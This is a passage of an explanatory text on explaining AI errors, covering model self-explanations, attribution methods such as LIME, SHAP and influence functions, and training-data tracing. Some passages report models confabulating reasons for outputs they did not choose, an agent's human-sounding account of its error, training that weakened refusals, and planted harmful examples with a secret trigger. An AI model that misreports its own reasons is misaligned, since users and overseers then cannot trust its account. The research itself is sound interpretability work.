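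On new questions, the trained copy got the whole prediction right 83.4 per cent of the time. Before this training, the figure was 8.9 per cent, largely because the model seldom predicted any change. Llama-3.1-8B, which received the same training about Qwen, reached 58.1 per cent. Being similar to the model it was explaining therefore helped the copy, although its explanations were about the original Qwen and its own behaviour might have shifted during training.

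Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) examined this shift in *Introspective Coupling*. They trained a model on explanations of its original behaviour, with a second term in the loss to discourage changes in how it answered ordinary questions. Some answers changed anyway. On hint questions where the original explanation no longer fitted the model's behaviour, the model's explanation matched its new behaviour 79 per cent of the time, even though every label described the original behaviour. The figure was 82 per cent for judgements of people's conduct in online stories and 63 per cent for refusals of requests.

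Without the second term, the behaviour changed more, and the explanations matched the old behaviour better than the new. Guo and colleagues also altered the network's activity at many points and compared the effects on its answers with the effects on its explanations. The two sets of effects were closely correlated (0.89), more so than in the model trained without the second term (0.53). This suggests that the computations behind the answers and the explanations had come to overlap, whereas Sarkar assumes that such an overlap is missing.

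The training works for a narrow kind of question. In these experiments, somebody already suspected a particular part of the input and asked what would happen without it. A farmer could ask such a model whether its answer would change without the snow, but would first have to suspect that the snow mattered. The training also needs thousands of cases that researchers have already explained correctly through experiments. No such cases exist for an unfamiliar kind of error, so the model's explanation could be as unreliable as it was before the training and look no different from a reliable one.

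A model can also explain an answer by producing a counterfactual. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten models classify texts and then edit each text as little as possible so that their own answer would change. They counted an explanation as faithful if the model did change its answer when given the edited text. The share of faithful explanations rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size, or more than 70 points over the roughly six doublings from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters.

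Asking a model to identify its reasons first made its edits smaller and closer to the evidence people had marked as important. But the edits tended to be less faithful, though a user would probably have found these explanations more convincing.

Larger models may have done better simply because they are better at writing a clearly positive film review, which has little to do with knowledge of themselves. One of the two tasks was to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and anyone can change the verdict by replacing "terrible" with "wonderful", without knowing how a particular model works. The edit is still useful evidence, because someone has tested it on the model. For the January photograph, a similar model might turn the dog into a poodle, which would change the output, but the farmers would learn nothing about the snow. Both of Kalyvas and colleagues' tasks had only two possible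 answers, so it's also unclear whether the trend holds for open questions.

### People misreport their reasons too

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed evidence that people often can't identify what influenced their behaviour. In one study, they asked passers-by to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but said they had chosen based on quality. When the researchers asked whether the position could have had an effect, virtually everyone denied it.

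Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people work out such explanations from common beliefs about what usually causes what. They pointed out that onlookers, who have no access to the person's mind, tend to give the same explanations. The chatbot that mentions pointed ears is a similar case.

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials they used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked the person to explain the choice. People noticed the switch in at most about a quarter of these trials. Otherwise they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes citing features that only the rejected face had. The researchers called this choice blindness.

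Lindsey ran a comparable test on Claude. He inserted a word Claude would not have chosen into its answer, such as "bread" in reply to a question about a painting, and asked whether it had meant to write the word. Claude usually called it a mistake. But when Lindsey had also injected the concept of bread into Claude's earlier activity, Claude more often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason. Claude may therefore have been comparing the word with its own earlier activity, so changing that activity could mislead it.

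These parallels are a good reason not to hold models to a standard of self-knowledge that people don't meet. They also show that a person's fluent explanation can be sincere and still be wrong. But the studies don't show that people are always mistaken about their reasons. Someone who has worked through a long division on paper can usually point to the step that went wrong, much as a reader can find an error in a chain of thought that the answer depended on.

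The comparison is weaker for Replit's agent. When a person claims to have panicked, others can observe their body, and colleagues may know how they have reacted before. The person may also remember more than the conversation contains. The agent's account came from a model that had learned from people's accounts of their own mistakes, so the fact that it sounds human isn't evidence that the cause was similar.

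Researchers can also check a model's account more easily than a person's. Nisbett and Wilson could not erase a shopper's memory of the first choice, rearrange the stockings and repeat the test. Researchers can do the equivalent with a model as often as they like, and Young did it with 35,856 hinted questions. A user who has only the transcript, or whose provider has since replaced the model, can't repeat the test and is left with the model's own account.

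## Can we tell which part of the input caused an error?

Input attribution scores each part of an input, such as a word or a patch of a photograph, by its contribution to the output. An investigator computes the scores from the network's parameters, or from its outputs on altered inputs, without asking the system for its reasons, so attribution works even on the village's camera. It addresses only one of the farmer's four questions, which was about the part of the photograph that made the difference.

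### Gradient maps

Training computes the slope of the loss for every parameter. The same calculation can give the slope of an output for every input value. If S is the network's score for "wolf" and x is the list of pixel values, the gradient map is

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

Each value in the map is the rate at which the wolf score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced these maps for layered image classifiers and called them saliency maps.

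An input's slope does not measure how much that input contributed to the score. In the two-weight spam filter, the slopes of the score z are the weights, so "prize" gets the same value whether a message contains the word ten times or not at all. Multiplying each slope by the input value solves this problem but does not solve saturation. When z is 10, the filter's output p is 0.99995 and its slope is only about 0.00005, so the map would be almost blank for one of the filter's most confident classifications.

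Integrated Gradients, a popular refinement, avoids saturation. It starts from a baseline input that represents the absence of evidence, such as a black image, and moves to the real input in small steps. For each input value, it averages the slopes along the way and multiplies the average by the total change in that value to get its score. If the words in a message raise z from 0 to 10, their scores add up to 0.49995, the full rise in p.

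### LIME

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) and doesn't need the network's parameters. To explain one verdict on a photograph, an investigator takes these steps:

1. Divide the photograph into regions.
2. Make many copies, each with a random selection of regions greyed out.
3. Run the network on every copy and record its probability for "wolf".
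4. Give more weight to the copies that are most like the original.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the probability from which regions are present, and use its coefficients as the scores.

The linear model has to match the network only near this photograph. Its scores depend on how the investigator draws the regions and how quickly the weights fall with distance. Because the copies are random, two runs on the same photograph can also give different scores, a problem Bove and colleagues call instability.

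The 2016 paper describes a case similar to the village's camera. The researchers used a deliberately bad classifier that output "wolf" for pictures with snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" for the rest. They showed 27 people ten of its predictions, including a husky in snow labelled as a wolf. Ten people trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After they saw LIME's explanations, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The study was small, and nearly half the participants had thought of snow before seeing the explanations.

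### Shapley values

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among its participants. Each participant's share is the average amount they add when they join, taken over every possible order of joining. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used this rule to build a family of attribution methods called SHAP, treating the input features as the participants and the model's output as the proceeds. They proved that, within a broad class of methods, only one way of dividing the credit has a certain set of desirable properties.

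Suppose a spam filter checks a message for a link and the word "urgent". It outputs 0.2 with neither, 0.5 with only the link, 0.3 with only the word, and 0.9 with both. The message contains both.

| Order | Credit to A | Credit to B |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| B first, then A | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.25 |

The two scores add up to 0.7, the full rise from 0.2 to 0.9. Alone, the link adds 0.3 and the word adds 0.1, so without any joint effect the output would have been 0.6. The remaining 0.3 appears only when both are present, and the Shapley rule splits it equally between them.

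Nobody can recover this from the scores. A second filter might output 0.2 with neither, 0.65 with only the link, 0.45 with only the word, and 0.9 with both. Here the link and the word have no joint effect, but their scores are also 0.45 and 0.25. If both filters delete any message with an output above 0.6, removing the word "urgent" would lower the first filter's output to 0.5, so it would deliver the message. The second filter would output 0.65 and still delete it. Someone whose email was wrongly deleted therefore couldn't learn from the scores whether the filter would have delivered it without the word.

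Some versions of SHAP report joint effects separately, as *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* explains. For the first filter, the scores would be 0.3 for the link, 0.1 for the word and 0.3 for the pair. But a message of 50 words has 1,225 pairs, and larger groups can have joint effects too. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that single-feature scores can't represent even some very simple functions of correlated features, and recommends scoring whole groups of features instead.

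The exact calculation also quickly becomes impractical, because 20 features have more than a million combinations. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) says that the general-purpose version of SHAP approximates the answer by assuming that the features are independent and the model is linear. Most models can't run with a feature missing, so SHAP fills the gap with background values, as *To trust or not to trust an explanation* describes. A credit model might then have to score an impossible applicant, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job.

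*Explainable AI needs formalization* makes a different objection: gradients, LIME and SHAP can all assign importance to features that have no statistical connection with the correct answer. Suppose one sensor measures an animal's body heat plus the warmth of the air, and another measures only the air. A good model subtracts the second reading from the first, so air temperature gets a large score, although it alone gives no information about the species. The score would mislead a biologist who wanted to learn what distinguishes wolves, but it is useful to someone investigating an error, because the model does rely on the air sensor and a broken one could cause a false alarm.

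### Maps that survive a ruined network

A map that highlights the dog in a photograph looks convincing because a person would look at the dog too. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether such maps depend on anything the network has learned. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, with random numbers, one layer after another, starting at the output, and recomputed the maps after each step.

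Plain gradient maps changed, as they should, when the researchers randomized layers of the network. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative slopes as they pass back through the network, produced the same maps no matter how much of the network they randomized. Integrated Gradients maps still showed the outline of a bird, but their pattern of positive and negative values stopped resembling the original almost as soon as the top layers were random. A viewer who looked only at the outline would have missed this change.

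The researchers also trained networks on shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorise their training images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten zero. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines and needs no training.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that these results depend on the task. Its experiments used images with more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted that object, and its maps differed visibly from the ones it produced for a random network. The earlier results were probably different because a picture of a single object contains nothing else to highlight. The 2018 result is still a good reason to distrust a map that merely outlines the main object, but it doesn't prove that Guided Backpropagation is useless.

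### Cues that nobody suspects

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts in training data to see whether attribution would reveal them. In one task, networks estimated bone age from hand X-rays, and the researchers put a hospital tag on the X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty. They also tried stripes and a blurred background as shortcuts. A network counted as relying on a shortcut if adding it to other images switched the network's output to the associated category more than 85 per cent of the time. In the comparison networks, this happened less than 10 per cent of the time.

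They then measured how closely each map resembled an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. A value of 1 would mean the two were identical.

| Method | Bone age, network used the tag | Bone age, network ignored it | Dog breeds, network used the tag | Dog breeds, network ignored it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
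| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of several noisy copies of an image. The maps highlighted the tag when a network relied on it. But for dog breeds they highlighted it almost as much when the network ignored it, and the plain gradient did so slightly more. A user could easily have blamed the tag for an error it didn't cause. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur, even when the researchers knew about it.

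Someone who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at images without one. On such images, three of the four methods produced considerably different maps for networks that used the tag and networks that didn't, with similarities of 0.32 to 0.42. But in practice a user has one network and no unaffected copy to compare it with, and the map of an untagged X-ray can't highlight a tag. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some methods may be able to detect unknown cues, but its evidence also comes from comparing affected networks with unaffected ones, so it doesn't solve this problem.

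Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. On a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), the median rating for a classifier that relied on a planted cue was 4 without an explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps. It was still 3 when the researchers warned participants about possible false cues. Participants rejected the classifier, with a median of 2, only when they had both the warning and a different tool, TCAV, which tests a network for concepts that the user names in advance.

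### When methods disagree

A user who doubts one explanation method can try another, and often gets a different answer. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists who used these methods at work, 21 of whom had often run into such disagreements. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

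The researchers compared six methods on four datasets. The methods disagreed more about text than about tables of personal records. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one in ten of the 11 highest-scoring words in news items had the same rank in both lists. On photographs, LIME and a version of SHAP shared 95 per cent of their top regions. These two methods work in similar ways, and a photograph has far fewer regions than pixels. The pixel rankings from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001.

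Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. On criminal-justice records with seven features, plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed with gradients multiplied by inputs, but the two pairs disagreed with each other, as we would expect if the first pair measures sensitivity and the second measures contribution. Users seldom make this distinction. When Krishna and colleagues showed people conflicting explanations, in 86 per cent of responses people used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they had no way to decide.

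### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved that some of the most popular methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, can do no better than guessing at certain questions. The theorem has four conditions:

- The method is complete, meaning that its scores add up to the output for this input minus the average output for the baseline inputs.
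- The method is linear. If a model simply adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's score comes from its own function.
- The model belongs to a class flexible enough to behave one way near the input and another way further off. Neural networks easily meet this condition.
- The user has only the scores, and wants to know how the output would respond if a feature changed within some range around its present value.

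Suppose a user's rule for reading the scores detects a certain behaviour with probability at least p in every model that has it. Then for some model without that behaviour, the rule raises a false alarm with probability at least p, so in the worst case it does no better than tossing a weighted coin.

To see why, suppose two networks rate a photograph by one feature, the brightness of its background, which is 0 in the baseline and 10 in the actual photograph.

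| Brightness | 0 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of the first network | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Output of the second network | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

A complete method must give brightness a score of 0.7 in both cases, because both outputs go from 0.2 to 0.9. But darkening the background from 10 to 9 lowers the first output and raises the second. The score depends on the outputs at the two ends of the range, so it doesn't show how the output changes near one end, which is what the user wants to know. Linearity extends the argument to many features, because one can build such a pair of functions for each feature separately. The argument fails if the model is known to be a straight line, because a rise of 0.7 over 10 units then means a slope of 0.07 everywhere.

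This also undermines a common way of grading explanations. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that some evaluations check whether the scores add up to the change in output, which is automatically true for complete methods. Both scores of 0.7 would pass this check.

The theorem describes worst cases, so the methods may still work well on many real networks. It doesn't cover plain gradients, which are not complete, and a gradient by definition gives the right answer for a very small change. For a larger change, the user can run the model on the changed input. Running both networks at a brightness of 9 shows the difference that is missing from the scores. Bilodeau and colleagues show that repeated runs can answer such questions in general, though a question about many features at once may need many runs.

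### Using the scores to choose what to test

Defenders of attribution can accept all of this and make the weaker claim that the scores suggest a cause, which an experiment on the model then tests. Greying out each region of the January photograph alone takes 50 runs if it has 50 regions, and greying out every pair takes another 1,225. If LIME ranks the snow first, the villagers can start by replacing the snow. If the output changes to "husky" whatever they replace it with, the evidence for their explanation comes from those runs rather than from LIME. They would have wasted a few runs if the score had been misleading.

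This approach can also uncover a fault that nobody planted. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) describes a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christian and atheist ones with a test accuracy of 92.4 per cent. LIME removed and restored words and measured how the probabilities changed. This exposed a quirk of the collection that had made the task much easier than it would be elsewhere. Such faults are easier to spot in text than in images, because a reader can recognise an irrelevant word at once but can't recognise a background blur from a list of highlighted regions.

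Adebayo and colleagues give similar advice for visible cues. An investigator who suspects that a hospital tag caused an error should compute maps for images that contain the tag, and for the output that the tag is thought to make more likely. The investigator should also remove the tag and run the network again, because the maps in Adebayo's study often highlighted a tag that the network ignored.

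### Language models

Removing part of the input is harder with text, because a sentence with missing words may be unlike anything the model saw in training. *LIME-LLM* (2026) replaces LIME's deletions with fluent rewrites. But it evaluates the resulting explanations by how well they match the words that people marked as important, which measures whether they are plausible, not whether they are faithful to the model.

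*Jacobian Scopes* (2026) found a related problem with Integrated Gradients, which performs poorly on language models because the path from a blank baseline passes through inputs that don't resemble text. It can still be better than the alternatives. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) tested rankings of tokens on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by comparing how well the model retained the correct answer with the top tokens present and with them masked. For Integrated Gradients, the difference was 61.6 points in reading comprehension, 14.6 in factual recall and 11.1 on film reviews, compared with 29.2, 8.7 and 1.7 for slopes multiplied by inputs. Both papers promote their own methods, so neither comparison is neutral. The large differences between tasks suggest that success on one is a poor guide to success on another.

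The tests are also in dispute. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) found that two common measures can make comparisons between methods unfair, because methods with different average scores leave different amounts of text in place. Once this was corrected, the methods still differed, with some highlighting a few decisive tokens and others a broad spread. So the disagreement that Krishna and colleagues measured on an older text classifier persists.

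When a model writes out its reasoning, tracing the answer back through the intermediate steps instead of directly to the question helps. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) did this and did better in all 40 comparisons on two sets of questions, with an average improvement of 11 per cent. These were the developers' own tests, on models with up to 8 billion parameters. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) covers six models but only seven prompts.

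The impossibility theorem applies to language models too, and *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) found a similar weakness in practice. The study applied SHAP to 116 features inside a language model, not to the words of the prompt, and then altered each feature to measure its effect. For a simple linear classifier that read these features, SHAP's scores had a modest correlation (0.26) with the size of the effects but practically none (−0.05) with their direction. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that the usual methods fail because gradients don't predict the effect of changes as large as those a person would make, and deletions test the model on inputs unlike those in its training data. It proposes including masked text in the training as a remedy.

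Direct tests also have a limit, because a language model may not need the input. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) removed the sentences that seemed to support a model's statement and found that the model could often produce something similar from memory. When DeepSeek-V3 gave 3 July as Kalai's birthday, his name and the word "birthday" would presumably have received high attribution scores. But the question contained the same words when the model answered 15 June, so those words can't explain why it gave one wrong date rather than the other.

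## Can an error be traced to the examples that taught it?

The text DeepSeek-V3 learned from might show why its wrong birthdays were likely outputs, which the words of the question can't explain. Training-data attribution estimates which training examples led to an output. To address the farmer's question about training, it would find the photographs that taught the village camera's network to output "wolf" for a husky in snow.

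### Training again without one example

The ideal test is leave-one-out retraining. An investigator removes one example from the training set, retrains the model with everything else unchanged, and checks whether the error remains. The example's score is the change in the loss on the misjudged input. If removing one wolf photograph lowers the loss on the husky photograph, the wolf photograph contributed to the error.

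Scoring every example this way takes one training run per example. Google's eye-disease system learned from 128,175 photographs, so its developers would have to train another 128,175 networks. Scoring every document in Olmo 3's pretraining text would take billions of runs.

Chance also makes errors hard to trace. Retraining with only a new random seed can change the output for a photograph, as it did in D'Amour and colleagues' ResNets, so an error that disappears after retraining may have disappeared by luck. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, found that on ImageNet even real retraining gave noisy scores.

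The test can also miss the cause when many examples teach the same thing. Suppose the network outputs "wolf" for any dog-like animal in snow if most such animals in the training photographs were wolves, and the photographs showed 90 wolves and 10 huskies in snow. Removing any one wolf leaves 89 against 10, so the network still calls a husky in snow a wolf. An investigator who removed the wolves one at a time would conclude that none of the 90 mattered. Removing them in groups would reveal the cause, but only if the investigator already suspected the snow.

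Sometimes the cause is a missing example. The camera might have worked if it had been trained on another hundred photographs of huskies in snow, but removing photographs would not show this. If Kalai's birthday appears nowhere in DeepSeek's training text, there may be no document that taught the model the wrong date.

### A shortcut from statistics

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a method from the 1970s and 1980s that estimates, without retraining, the effect of removing a training example. It starts from the parameters that give the lowest average loss, where each example's gradient pulls the parameters in its own direction but the pulls cancel out. Without one example, the parameters shift until the remaining pulls cancel again.

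The size of the shift depends on the curvature, which is the rate at which the slope of the loss changes as the parameters move. If the loss curves steeply, a small shift is enough to restore the balance. If it is nearly flat, the parameters have to move a long way. For an example z among n examples,

shift in parameters ≈ (1/n) × curvature⁻¹ × gradient of loss(z)

With one parameter, this means dividing by the curvature. With more, the curvature is a table called the Hessian, with a row and a column for every parameter, and the computer has to invert it. The computer then multiplies the shift by the slopes of the loss on the misjudged input to predict how much that loss would change.

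The formula is easy to check on a model that fits a single parameter θ to the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 12. If the loss for each number x is ½(θ − x)², the average loss is lowest when θ is the mean, 6. The gradient for each number is θ − x, and the curvature is 1.

| Number removed | Gradient | Predicted shift | True shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | +1.0 | +1.33 |
| 4 | 2 | +0.5 | +0.67 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
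| 12 | −6 | −1.5 | −2.0 |

Removing 12 leaves 2, 4 and 6, whose mean is 4, so the true shift is −2. The prediction of −1.5 is too small because the formula uses the curvature from all four numbers. Adding up the curvature from the remaining three and still dividing by four gives 0.75, and −1.5 / 0.75 = −2. The gap shrinks as examples are added. If 100 numbers have a mean of 6 and one of them is 12, the formula predicts a shift of −0.06 from removing it, and the true shift is −0.0606. Even with four numbers, the formula correctly ranks them by how much removing each one would shift the mean.

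Koh and Liang tested the method on an actual error, a handwritten digit that a logistic classifier had misread. They removed each of the 500 training images with the largest scores in turn, retrained the classifier each time, and found that the loss on the digit changed almost exactly as predicted. They also found that a training image can be influential without resembling the test image. One training image of a 7, which a search for similar images would have missed, made the classifier less likely to recognise another 7 because the model treated the two as very different.

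### Scaling up to language models

For a model with 7 billion parameters, the Hessian would have 49 quintillion entries. Koh and Liang avoided writing out the table by computing only its effect on particular lists of slopes, but that still takes a lot of computation for a large network. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic used an approximation that treats each layer separately and needs less computation. They were the first to use influence functions on language models with at least 810 million parameters.

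The highest-scoring passages varied considerably with the size of the model. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026), which reviews this work, reports that the scores mostly reflected surface features of the text rather than its meaning, though larger models seem to draw on more abstract similarities.

Grosse and colleagues traced answers from an AI assistant, but they did so using smaller models that had only been through pretraining. They note that their results concern how a response became part of a model's initial repertoire, not why the finished assistant chose it over another. For the birthday error, such an analysis might show why 3 July was a likely continuation, but later training could still be the reason the model chose it over "I don't know".

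### Doubts about the formula

The derivation assumes that training has reached a single lowest point. This is reasonable for logistic regression, but a layered network has many low points, and developers usually stop training before reaching any of them.

Basu and colleagues measured how much this matters, starting with tiny networks that classify iris flowers from a few measurements. They compared the ranking of training examples by influence with the ranking from retraining, using a correlation in which 1 means the same order. The correlation was 0.97 for a network trained with a term in the loss that keeps parameters small, and 0.51 without that term. Widening a network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it.

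The comparison itself may be part of the problem. Basu and colleagues retrained these networks by continuing from the finished parameters for 7,500 steps, which may produce a different result from retraining from scratch. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues considered the cause of the fragility unclear and re-examined how researchers had checked the estimates.

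*Steering by Influence* (2026) points out that the curvature table for a large network often has no usable inverse, which leaves the formula undefined. In practice, researchers replace the table with a better-behaved one and add a constant, called damping, to the curvature. In the example with four numbers, damping of 0.5 would change the predicted shift from −1.5 to −1, because the computer would divide by 1.5 instead of 1.

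Bae and colleagues showed in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) that the modified formula estimates how the finished network would change if someone adjusted the weight of one example while keeping the network's parameters and its outputs on the training data close to their current values. This change, called the proximal Bregman response, isn't the same as what the network would have learned without the example. Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates against this response, so their check doesn't establish that retraining would have given the same result.

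### Do the top examples contain what the model learned?

Sindlinger and colleagues avoided some of these difficulties by training two language models, one on the full text and one on the text without any sentence that their filters had identified as having a certain property, such as the use of "himself" or "herself". If the first model could tell "The boy hurt himself" from "The boy hurt herself" and the second could not, the removed sentences had presumably taught the first model the difference. The researchers then checked whether influence functions found those sentences.

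On average, sentences with the property scored higher than those without it, but the ten highest-scoring sentences for a particular output often lacked it. With the best of three methods, up to 86 per cent of the top ten had the property for phrases such as "there are few cars". The figure was only 30 per cent for "himself" and "herself", and at most 35 per cent for facts. BM25, a standard search tool that matches words, found sentences with "himself" or "herself" every time.

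Many of the other sentences were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" doesn't contain "himself", but it could help a model learn that "boy" goes with masculine pronouns. Tracing facts was harder. In a model trained on Wikipedia, 66 per cent of the top ten sentences for a fact mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris but not France. Some were fragments, such as the dateline "Buenos Aires, October 23." Someone tracing a false answer might therefore find fragments like this instead of a false statement.

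The facts a model learns may also lack a clear source. The Wikipedia model correctly recalled about 660 of the facts that its text supported. The researchers then removed the sentences that mentioned both halves of each fact. For less common names, they removed every sentence that mentioned either half. A new model trained on the remaining text still got roughly 400 of the 660 right.

The models were small and trained once each, and the researchers searched only a sample of about 5 million sentences. But they knew the correct answer and an incorrect alternative, and for two of the four grammatical patterns the method worked well only when it compared those answers. The farmer's question about the camera also requires a comparison, because the farmer wants to know what favoured "wolf" over "husky".

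### Deleting the examples, or rewriting them

If the top-scoring examples cause a behaviour, deleting them should weaken it. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested this in the stage of training that uses demonstrations. They selected 2.5 per cent of the examples, either by influence or at random, and retrained. One behaviour they studied in OLMo2-7B was refusing harmful requests. The table gives the model's scores on HarmBench, a test of such refusals, when the selected examples were those supposed to encourage refusal. The unmodified model scored 0.841.

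| Change to the selected examples | Selected by influence | Selected at random |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Counted twice | 0.816 | 0.853 |
| Answers rewritten to discourage refusal | 0.416 | 0.631 |

Deleting the influential examples weakened refusal slightly less than deleting random ones. Counting the influential examples twice also weakened refusal, although it should have made refusal stronger. Only rewriting the answers made a large difference, and it worked much better on the influential examples. Luo and colleagues found the same pattern in four models for a different behaviour, declining to answer questions that have no known answer.

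So influence scores can identify good places to change a model's behaviour, but this doesn't make them good explanations. Rewriting an answer teaches the model something new, so the success of the rewritten answers isn't evidence that the original ones caused the behaviour. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that rewriting doesn't test the scores' prediction.

### Other ways to search

Nobody knows which examples in an ordinary training set are responsible for an error, so Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, planted a small number of harmful examples in a harmless collection. They trained Llama-2-7B on the mixture and traced its harmful answers back to the training examples. Of the ten examples that standard influence functions ranked highest for each answer, only 0.1 per cent were planted ones. The figure was 99.6 per cent for the researchers' own method, which compares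 the model's internal activity on different examples. Another method, LESS, reached 90.4 per cent in this test but only 12.1 per cent when the planted examples contained a secret trigger. A deliberately planted fault can therefore be easy to find, but an ordinary error may come from thousands of harmless-looking examples that have little in common.

The search can also run in reverse. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, trained a small model briefly towards one of its own outputs and, separately, away from it. They then looked for the training passages whose loss differed most between the two versions. Fully retraining the model without the top passages made the outputs less likely than retraining it without those chosen by three rival methods, but they tested this on only four outputs. In a quicker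 test on factual text, plain word matching was better at choosing the single most influential passage.

A third approach, trajectory methods, follows the actual course of training to estimate how the change an example makes at one step carries through the later ones. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, found that existing versions assumed plain gradient descent, although developers usually train with AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each parameter and carries over part of earlier steps. In one set of runs with GPT-2, correcting this assumption raised the correlation between estimated and true effects from 0.48 to 0.84. With Llama 3.2-1B and a larger step size than in that model's best runs, the correlation rose only from 0.16 to 0.28. The true effects came from omitting an example at a single step, so they don't measure what would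 happen if the example had never been in the training data.

### Tracing a concept or a component

Ordinary influence scores depend on the exact wording of an output, much of which may be unrelated to the error. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that recommended violent revenge and also mentioned identity checks and privacy. The standard method pointed to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and cooking. When the researchers replaced the output with a pattern of internal activity that represented "evil", similar to the patterns Lindsey injected into Claude, the method pointed to examples about crime, conspiracy theories and slavery.

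They tested the scores by removing data and retraining. Half of the examples in their training sets were deliberately bad, such as wrong medical advice or faulty code. After the highest-scoring examples were removed, another language model rated the retrained model as substantially less "evil". Concept scores worked better than standard ones. Deletion may have worked here but not for Luo and colleagues because the bad examples made up so much of the data.

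Concept scores took as long to compute as standard ones, about 20 minutes for 1,000 examples. A much simpler method, which only measures how strongly each example activates the pattern, took 57 seconds. It did best on a collection of real conversations, but sometimes failed completely when the training examples were about a different subject from the test questions. All these methods require the investigator to name the concept first, such as "snow" in the husky case.

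In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) traced a component of the network instead. They studied induction heads, parts of a language model that help it continue a repeated sequence by making "B" more likely after "A B … A". The most influential examples were highly repetitive, including computer code and strings of nonsense such as "AczgAczgAczg". When the researchers removed the most influential examples, up to 10 per cent of the training examples, the heads formed later. Removing the same number at random had almost no effect.

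But the heads still formed and eventually became about as strong as before. Chen and colleagues call them a "collective property" of the training data. This is the same problem as with the 90 wolves. Identifiable examples can speed up a component's development even if it doesn't depend on any of them, so deleting the examples behind an unwanted component might only delay it.

### Who has the data?

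An investigator who wants to trace an error needs much more than the person who suffered from it usually has.

| Method | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Word search | The training data |
| Influence functions | The training data and the final parameters |
| Trajectory methods | The training data, a log of the batches and step sizes, and parameters from along the way |
| Retraining | The training data, the code and settings, and enough computing power |

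Usually only the developer has all of this. Companies that release a model's parameters often keep the training data to themselves, and users of a commercial chatbot typically have neither. Olmo 3 is an exception because its data is open, but the work still takes a lot of computing. Sindlinger and colleagues used 1,730 hours of graphics-chip time, including failed runs, for models trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens. Olmo 3's pretraining text is about a thousand times larger.

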